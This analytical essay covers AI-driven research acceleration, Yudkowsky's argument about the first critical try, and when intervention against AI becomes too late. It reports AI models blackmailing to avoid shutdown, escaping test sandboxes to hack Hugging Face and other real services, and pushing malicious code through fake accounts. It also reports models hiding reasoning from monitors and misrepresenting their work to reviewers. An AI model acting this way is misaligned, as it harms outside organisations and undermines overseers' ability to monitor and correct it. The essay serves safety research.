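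Other shortages could have the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for training and experiments. Human labour matters for as long as AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates AI progress that gets more research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. The remaining human tasks hold back the rest, so a company could have an enormous amount of AI labour and still wait for a few people to make decisions. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those limits would prevent an intelligence explosion.

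### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that AI agents already did much of the company's work. In mid-August, the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

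A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

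Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but it doesn't double the speed of research. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve, so the rate could understate the agents' progress. It could also overstate their usefulness, because if agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. OpenAI makes a similar point about bottlenecks, and in September it reported that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

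Counts of code have the same weakness. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, notes that if the rest of research is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise useful output only so far. The LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's November charts as an example. Researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July and the code changed per contributor had risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up anywhere, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. But the number of experiments may have levelled off because OpenAI was short of chips to run them, or because its researchers were running better ones. Either way, the charts are a reason not to treat tokens or lines of code as a measure of research.

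Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components were becoming automated, with people still involved.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict that finding the next month when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could matter a lot while the overall pace stays the same, for instance if it offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace may also have changed within weeks. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from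 an assessment of the overall pace, for which Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with unusually good access to Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

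METR's public case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so the figures may not apply to more complicated work.

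The graph also allows a less dramatic reading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts METR's conclusion but says that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR saw rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration have very different consequences, and a year of data is not much to tell them apart.

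The index can't show why models are improving faster, because scores reflect extra chips and human work as well as AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's access gives its judgement considerable weight, but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR disclosed these redactions.

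Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

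A small experiment gives more direct evidence about individual researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this comparison more trustworthy than a survey, but the experiment covered only one task with an easily measured result, and the results of much research are harder to measure.

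### From faster research to a loop

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the Anthropic study, estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, the whole acceleration must come from software, so Cotra estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and squares that figure, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

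Cotra warns that her figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on assumptions about how research works. Estimates from Anthropic's staff agree with it but are only mild support, since people can't easily judge how long their work would have taken without AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The speedup may not compound. A company can double its pace once, by giving everyone a better tool, and then stay at the new pace. A self-sustaining loop requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even if nobody adds chips or staff. Cotra's assumption about experiments also makes such a loop harder to get. If doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, much of the gain from better AI doesn't carry over to the next model, and with a fixed stock of chips r would have to be above 2 unless experiments also needed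 less compute. AI companies are adding chips quickly, so progress could keep accelerating without a software-only loop. But the acceleration would then depend on factories and power stations, which governments can see and regulate.

METR's finding is nevertheless strong evidence against the view that AI would contribute little to AI research for years. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence now supports the claim that AI is substantially speeding up research in at least one leading company, with people still choosing the research priorities, but it doesn't yet establish that r is above the threshold.

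### Revised forecasts

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project uses this kind of evidence to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that his colleague Eli's forecast moved by a similar amount. A later update in 2026 moved the project's dates slightly earlier again. Cotra thinks METR's study of Anthropic points to earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the team behind *AI 2027*, have projected.

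The forecasts depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. The original AI Futures model relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one of that model's 33 parameters, which determines whether the horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research around 2032. That forecast dates from February, nine months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

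## Why the first dangerous system may allow no second try

*AGI Ruin*, which MIRI carries on its website, is largely about why Yudkowsky expects people to fail the first critical try.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that with unlimited retries they would work out the answers themselves within a century. His standard for success is also low. He would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic because people will have to succeed with roughly the methods they have now, against a deadline and without a retry.

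### The argument in four premises

*AGI Ruin* is a list of difficulties, but one argument connects many of them:

1. People can train an AI to be safe only while it is too weak to kill them, because they need to see its failures and correct them.
2. A dangerous AI operates under different conditions. It has options that the weak one lacked, and it thinks in ways that the weak one could not.
3. Some failures appear only under those conditions.
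4. Nobody can correct a failure that happens under those conditions, because it kills everyone.

If all four premises are true, safety measures must work the first time against problems that nobody has seen.

The first premise follows from how companies train AI, by rewarding behaviour that scores well. This can make an AI less rude, because a rude answer does little harm and operators can give it a low score. They can't use the same trial and error to teach an AI not to kill them, because if an attempt succeeded, they would not be alive to score it.

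The second premise also applies to people. A cashier who has never stolen from the till may be honest, or she may know that the manager counts the money every night. We can't tell much from her record about what she would do with the keys to a bank vault and no manager. The good record of an AI that is too weak to escape its operators' control is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's main example for the third premise is an AI that behaves well to deceive its testers. This takes some ability, so the weakest systems won't do it. He reasons that if deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will appear after it. But he has no evidence that its timing is average. If deception is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, there is a one in five chance that fewer than 20 per cent of the problems come after it, and the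 same chance that more than 80 per cent do.

Yudkowsky also appeals to human history. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour served that end fairly well. Then they developed contraception and many other technologies too quickly for natural selection to respond. Their behaviour did change late and abruptly, but this is only one example, and engineers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead and stop to investigate.

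The fourth premise is nearly a definition, since Yudkowsky calls an AI dangerous when its failure would be fatal. The third is therefore the main one to dispute. A new problem might appear only at a dangerous level and still do no harm because earlier training covered it, much as a vaccine can protect against a strain its developers never saw. Yudkowsky's argument works only if earlier training fails to cover at least one fatal problem, which is a stronger claim than the third premise appears to make.

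Yudkowsky also argues that time is limited. He guesses that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and knowledge of the methods spreads. An agreement among the strongest developers would only delay this unless hardware and software stopped improving worldwide. A careful company can't solve the problem by building only weak AI, because a less careful one will build something stronger.

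The number of projects matters even if each is fairly safe. If six projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of fatal failure, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 47 per cent. In practice the risks would not be independent, because companies could copy one another's safety methods, including both those that worked and those with hidden flaws.

### The line between before and after

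*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument by dividing AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it could do both, so it must never try. Engineers must then rely on ideas they could test only in the first period.

The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as often as they like but can't bring back from Mars for repairs. The comparison explains the difficulty well, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded. But its engineers understood the physics of spaceflight far better than anyone understands the inner workings of AI, and the probe had no goals of its own.

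The before-and-after version applies however an AI crosses the threshold, even if nobody notices at the time. The AI might improve itself, its developers might add chips, or people might give it control of more machines.

But the line may be less sharp than the two words suggest. An AI could become able to kill thousands of people well before it could kill everyone, and the survivors of such a disaster would learn from it. Where the line falls also depends on the world's defences. An AI that could defeat everyone in 2026 might fail in 2030 if governments had secured their computers and laboratories by then.

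### How far alignment training carries over

Nobody can safely test the move from AI that is too weak to be dangerous to AI that is dangerous. Researchers can test smaller changes by giving a model alignment training, which aims to make it behave as its developers intend, and then putting it in situations unlike those it trained on.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but not once the models could use tools and act by themselves. Anthropic knew it was giving its models tools, and its safety training still failed to cover the change, which is a mild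 version of Yudkowsky's second premise.

The researchers then tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4. Three kinds of test gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and the researchers measured how often it did. Amounts of training data are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
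| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing very similar bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they looked least like the tests. In the examples, a person had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, while in the tests the AI had the dilemma and could act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader, automated assessment of its behaviour.

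Training directly on imitations of the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations very different from the tests. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They also found that the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They caution that they tested a limited set of situations and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

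Other experiments have had mixed results. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), describes Anthropic research on "midtraining", a stage between a model's initial training and its alignment training. Teaching models their intended values at this stage cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one experiment and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a related method failed. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to vanish after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had shown aligned or misaligned AI.

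Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the success with ethical advice evidently did not settle whether alignment training generalizes well.

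Lindsey adds that failures may become harder to see, because people who check an AI by reading its reasoning will miss whatever it doesn't write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show that some safety lessons carry over, but nobody can yet use them to predict which ones will. Kutasov and colleagues found that advice works better than imitation by trying both and counting the failures. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do this with the first dangerous system, because a single failure may rule out a second try.

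### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their permitted limits and affected real organisations. The best-known case began in July, during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had isolated the models from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents communicated with one another in ways OpenAI had not expected, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. It says the agents were trying to solve the tests, so their behaviour was closer to cheating in an exam than to a bid for power.

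OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents had used an internal software service to communicate, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, complains that OpenAI had ignored repeated warnings, had not meaningfully supervised the test and took more than a week to notice that the model was loose. The extent of the damage also emerged slowly. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, covered the first disclosure on 22 July. Eight days later, Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reported that the agent had also gained access to four other public services.

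OpenAI responded by tightening the security of its research systems and monitoring its models' written reasoning more widely. In August, according to Huxiu, it also paused reinforcement learning on some of its most advanced models for two weeks. On 20 September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most advanced models. Eight days later it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

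Anthropic found four incidents of its own, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by outside parties. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious and notified everyone affected.

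The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a further case on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one test and found 10 in which agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The code was never added to the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

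AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. Its hacking tests no longer include internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has also improved its isolation and monitoring, as it explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this excused the model by rerunning the episode in a simulated copy. The model gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

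### Practice or unheeded warnings

A hopeful reading is that this is the kind of practice people need. The organisations discovered the failures, nobody died, and each fixed specific faults. OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in as unsafe, so part of the remedy was to apply them to its own research. It also changed its training standards, and Mowshowitz quotes its statement that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".

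A darker reading is that the incidents were warnings that changed too little. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026). A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* says METR remarked that it might be the last such warning, and complains that nobody has acted on it. That is unfair to OpenAI, whose two pauses and cancelled release were costly. But the second escape came only a month after the first pause began. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to AISI, a step it had never skipped before.

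Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the AISI test, but they also noticed more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. This matters because good behaviour that depends on recognising a test could disappear when the stakes are real, whereas better training might carry over to more powerful models.

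The hopeful reading is right about containment, where developers made concrete and mostly quick repairs. But better isolation and monitoring help only while they can still hold the AI. Beyond that point, safety would depend on having removed the model's willingness to break rules, and the incidents have done less to show that developers can do this. The time it took to notice the incidents is also worrying. Failing to notice a break-in for seven months did little harm in 2026, but an entire fast takeoff could take less time than that.

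### How much people can learn in advance

In a 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

*AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The disagreement is about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones. Collier makes a related criticism of the 2025 book, which she thinks relies on present AIs being so different from superintelligence that studying them is useless. She notes that developers have largely eliminated the open hostility of "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot from 2023 that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. But she agrees that the techniques that worked on such a small model may not work on much more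 capable ones. Harms's comparison with an asteroid doesn't address her criticism.

Yudkowsky gave a more direct answer in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*. Suppose that 24 things change between the level at which people survive a failure and the level at which they don't. People notice early signs of 12 and anticipate another 6. That leaves 6 that nobody has prepared for.

His numbers are only an illustration, and an opponent in the same discussion explained how they could mislead. A machine built in America usually works in Australia because few of the many differences between the two places affect it. One needs a reason to think that some unexpected difference will defeat people's safety measures before concluding that they will fail.

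An AI that hid its goals until it could win would pass every earlier test, because its behaviour would depend on whether it could win. If an AI has no such plan and merely makes mistakes, there is much less reason to expect its worst mistake to come only once it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for AI that conceals its goals and considerably weaker for AI with ordinary faults.

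In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a way to prepare for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue, which he calls "dangerous inputs". Researchers would first get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations and check that it isn't faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, until they could predict what it would do in a dangerous one. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with very alien motives could still be safe, as long as it followed instructions in the dangerous situations it actually met.

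This is a more achievable goal than giving an AI perfect values, which Yudkowsky doesn't demand either. But the plan depends on detecting an AI that fakes good behaviour, and Lindsey's findings about unwritten reasoning suggest that such deception is getting harder to detect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most present models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

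### What several extra years would change

Some critics of *The Problem* objected that it tacitly assumed a very fast takeoff. If AIs about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence, they could do safety research and help defend against stronger systems. People would also have years to see what was coming. One critic estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

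Yudkowsky replied with a story about a city that raises a dragon, which can't hurt the city while it is young but could burn it down once grown. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, its keepers have only dealt with a dragon they could defeat, and they get one chance to find out whether their training works on one they can't. Another defender of *The Problem* doubted that anyone can predict such a window well enough to rely on it.

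The dragon story leaves out what the keepers could do with ten years. Much would depend on whether AI could help them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

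All ten faults have public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. No test exists for a problem that hasn't appeared yet, so people would have to judge the AI's work on it themselves. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that play down problems in their work and produce write-ups that convince reviewers the work succeeded when it didn't. An AI can therefore greatly speed up the measurable part of safety research while giving people false confidence in the rest.

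Extra years might also let developers combine several safeguards, so that one could catch what another missed. If three independent safeguards each failed 20 per cent of the time, all three would fail together less than 1 per cent of the time. But *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that many safeguards depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour, so they may all stop working at about the same point, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

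Yudkowsky's argument still applies to a slow takeoff, but it is weaker because a fatal mistake would be less likely. *AGI Ruin* predicts that after a sharp gain in ability, many safety measures would fail at about the same time. A slow takeoff would spread these failures out, so people could fix one before the next occurred.

Suppose people have a fix for each of the 18 problems they had noticed or imagined in Yudkowsky's example, that the fixes succeed or fail independently, and that one failure is fatal. If each fix has a 95 per cent chance of working on the dangerous system, the chance that all 18 work is only about 40 per cent. If years of practice raise each fix's chance to 99 per cent, the chance that all 18 work rises to about 83 per cent. The six problems that nobody had foreseen would add to the risk, though with more time people might discover some of them.

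The time limit would still apply in a slow takeoff, because more projects would reach the dangerous level and each would be under pressure to move on before it understood its last failure. Extra years reduce the risk only if developers hold back stronger systems while they investigate weaker ones, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August 2026.

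## When it becomes too late to intervene

Extra years help only if people can still change the outcome, and Kokotajlo gives three examples of how they could lose that ability while AI still has no political power.

In the first case, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined to its own computers because nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release an unaligned AI of their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only the first company's AI will be strong enough to oppose it, and that AI is unaligned too. Kokotajlo considers it too late to prevent an AI takeover at this point, even if the takeover takes years and the first company never releases its own AI.

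The second example involves only weak, narrow AIs. They work throughout the economy and have begun to drive a slow takeoff. Their abilities grow much faster than anyone's skill at making them safe, but they earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

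In the third scenario, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and politics has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people who worry about AI might also break up or get worse at finding the truth.

The first example is the most convincing, because the conclusion follows once nobody can stop the rivals. The other two assume that the opposition or the confusion will last, and politics is rarely so stable. Tobacco companies were rich and well connected in 1950, yet many governments later restricted smoking. But that took decades, and a similar change in policy would not help if it came after AI had grown strong enough to resist it.

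In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, another essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return will probably come much earlier than the day an unaligned AI builds swarms of nanobots. It could be the day the AI's makers deploy it or finish training it, or even years before that, if less advanced AI has already sent events off course. World output, which Christiano uses to define a slow takeoff, might not have begun to accelerate by then, so he thinks it is a poor guide to how much time is left.

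### Too late for whom, and with what

A commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The commenter's example was a falling 1 kg ball. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on how it might be stopped. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so if the only means is a net that can hold X units, the point of no return comes after X/9.8 seconds. That is 5 seconds for a net that holds 49 units and 10 seconds for one that holds 98.

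The commenter worried that planning around the point of no return would be circular. Nobody can find the date first and then choose how to intervene, because the date depends on which means of intervention are available. Someone deciding whether to spend the next three years working for an AI treaty has the same problem, because the date depends on whether a treaty is one of those means.

Kokotajlo agreed, but said he hadn't made this mistake, since his definition refers to a "we" with some amount of influence to lose. The critic replied that influence in the real world is so complicated that there is probably no single event after which it is too late. The critic added that a pessimist should think most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient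 Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of the little that remains is gone.

This reply implies that the point of no return may never arrive. If a group's influence halves every year and "mostly" means 90 per cent, the point is always about three years and four months away. It has a definite date only if influence drops sharply at some time, as it would if an AI suddenly became able to block a shutdown.

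In September 2022 Kokotajlo published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR means "point of no return"), so he evidently wanted a different concept by then. One way to answer the criticism is to replace the single date with an estimate of how much a particular action, started on a particular day, would still reduce the risk.

### One threshold and three deadlines

Suppose an AI will be able to resist shutdown in 24 months, and people have three ways to stop it. The laboratory that runs it can switch it off within a week. A national law would take 12 months to pass and enforce. A treaty with inspections would take 30 months.

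| Intervention | Time needed | Latest start | Result if people start in month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's off switch | 1 week | A week before month 24 | Works, with nearly four months to spare |
| National law | 12 months | Month 12 | Takes effect in month 32, eight months late |
| Verified treaty | 30 months | Six months ago | Takes effect in month 50, 26 months late |

The three deadlines for acting before the same threshold are years apart, and the treaty deadline has already passed. If the first clear alarm comes in month 20, the laboratory still has four months to act, but parliament's deadline passed eight months earlier, even though a member of parliament might believe there are four months left.

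The off switch, however, stops only one laboratory's AI. Suppose a rival in the same country is nine months behind and would reach the threshold in month 33. If the first laboratory switches off its AI when the alarm comes, and parliament starts work on a law the same day, the law takes effect in month 32, one month before the rival would reach the threshold. If the rival is only six months behind, the law is two months late. A fast intervention can therefore leave time for a slower one to take effect, but only if the leader's lead is large enough.

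Preparation also helps. If drafting the law and hiring inspectors takes nine of the 12 months, parliament could do that work early and leave the final vote and enforcement until after an alarm. If the alarm came in month 20, the remaining three months of work would end in month 23.

In reality, nobody would know that the threshold was in month 24. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any time between month 12 and month 36. A law that parliament starts on today will certainly be in time. If parliament starts in month 6, the chance is 75 per cent, in month 12 it is 50 per cent, and in month 20 it is about 17 per cent. Each month of waiting lowers the chance by about four percentage points, so no single month is the "point of no return", except perhaps month 24, when the chance reaches zero. This is close to the gradual loss that Kokotajlo's critic had in mind.

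These response times start when somebody notices the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides staying in control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It lists late warning signs and too little reaction time among the ways to lose control. Anthropic took about seven months to find the oldest of its 2026 break-ins. If the warning event in month 20 went unnoticed for that long, the alarm would come three months after the threshold, when even the off switch would be useless.

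### When people could switch AI off but won't

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a 2025 essay discussed on LessWrong, describes two points of no return. At the hard point, AI is powerful enough to prevent humanity from turning it off. After the soft point, people could turn the AI off in theory, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". By then AI might be too entangled with the economy, armed forces, international politics or people's romantic lives. According to the essay, the soft point is roughly as irreversible as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

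One commenter thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another mentioned GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew when GPT-5 came out and then restored for paying customers because so many people liked it. This shows that attachment to an AI can influence the company that runs it. But restoring a product did OpenAI little harm, and the company would presumably have been less willing to do so if it had thought the model was about to kill people.

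A stronger objection is that governments that refuse to act this year may act after an election or an accident, so it is unclear why their refusal now should count as a point of no return. The objector suggested that China's leader could decide that superintelligence has to be stopped, order a secret study of how to stop it and then demand international negotiations. In a democracy, voters who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that opposed it, although the objector conceded that four years between elections may be far too long.

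The author answered that the soft point comes when AI interests have captured so much of society that no independent will to govern remains, not when there is only a temporary lack of interest. That would be irreversible, but it is a much stronger condition than unwillingness. It would also be hard to recognise from inside, because a heavily lobbied government and one that can no longer decide anything for itself might vote the same way for years.

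Response times settle part of this dispute. Suppose that in the earlier example political will disappears in month 10 and returns in month 22. The off switch still works, so for the laboratory this is only a delay. But month 12 passes while nobody is willing to legislate, so for parliament the effects are permanent. A soft point does irreversible harm if it lasts until the available means are too slow.

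Another commenter placed the real point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge can no longer discover that an AI is misaligned or act on that knowledge. *AI 2027* reaches this point in the version of its scenario where companies keep racing, once the people investigating an AI called Agent-4 decide that it is innocent. They can still shut it down, and would if they knew the truth. This kind of failure may be the most worrying, because neither a better off switch nor a more determined government would prevent it.

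### What official documents mean by loss of control

Governments mostly use the term "loss of control", but their documents differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies the term to the risks that arise when people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Possible causes listed in the code include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the AI's goals. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower definition, which requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

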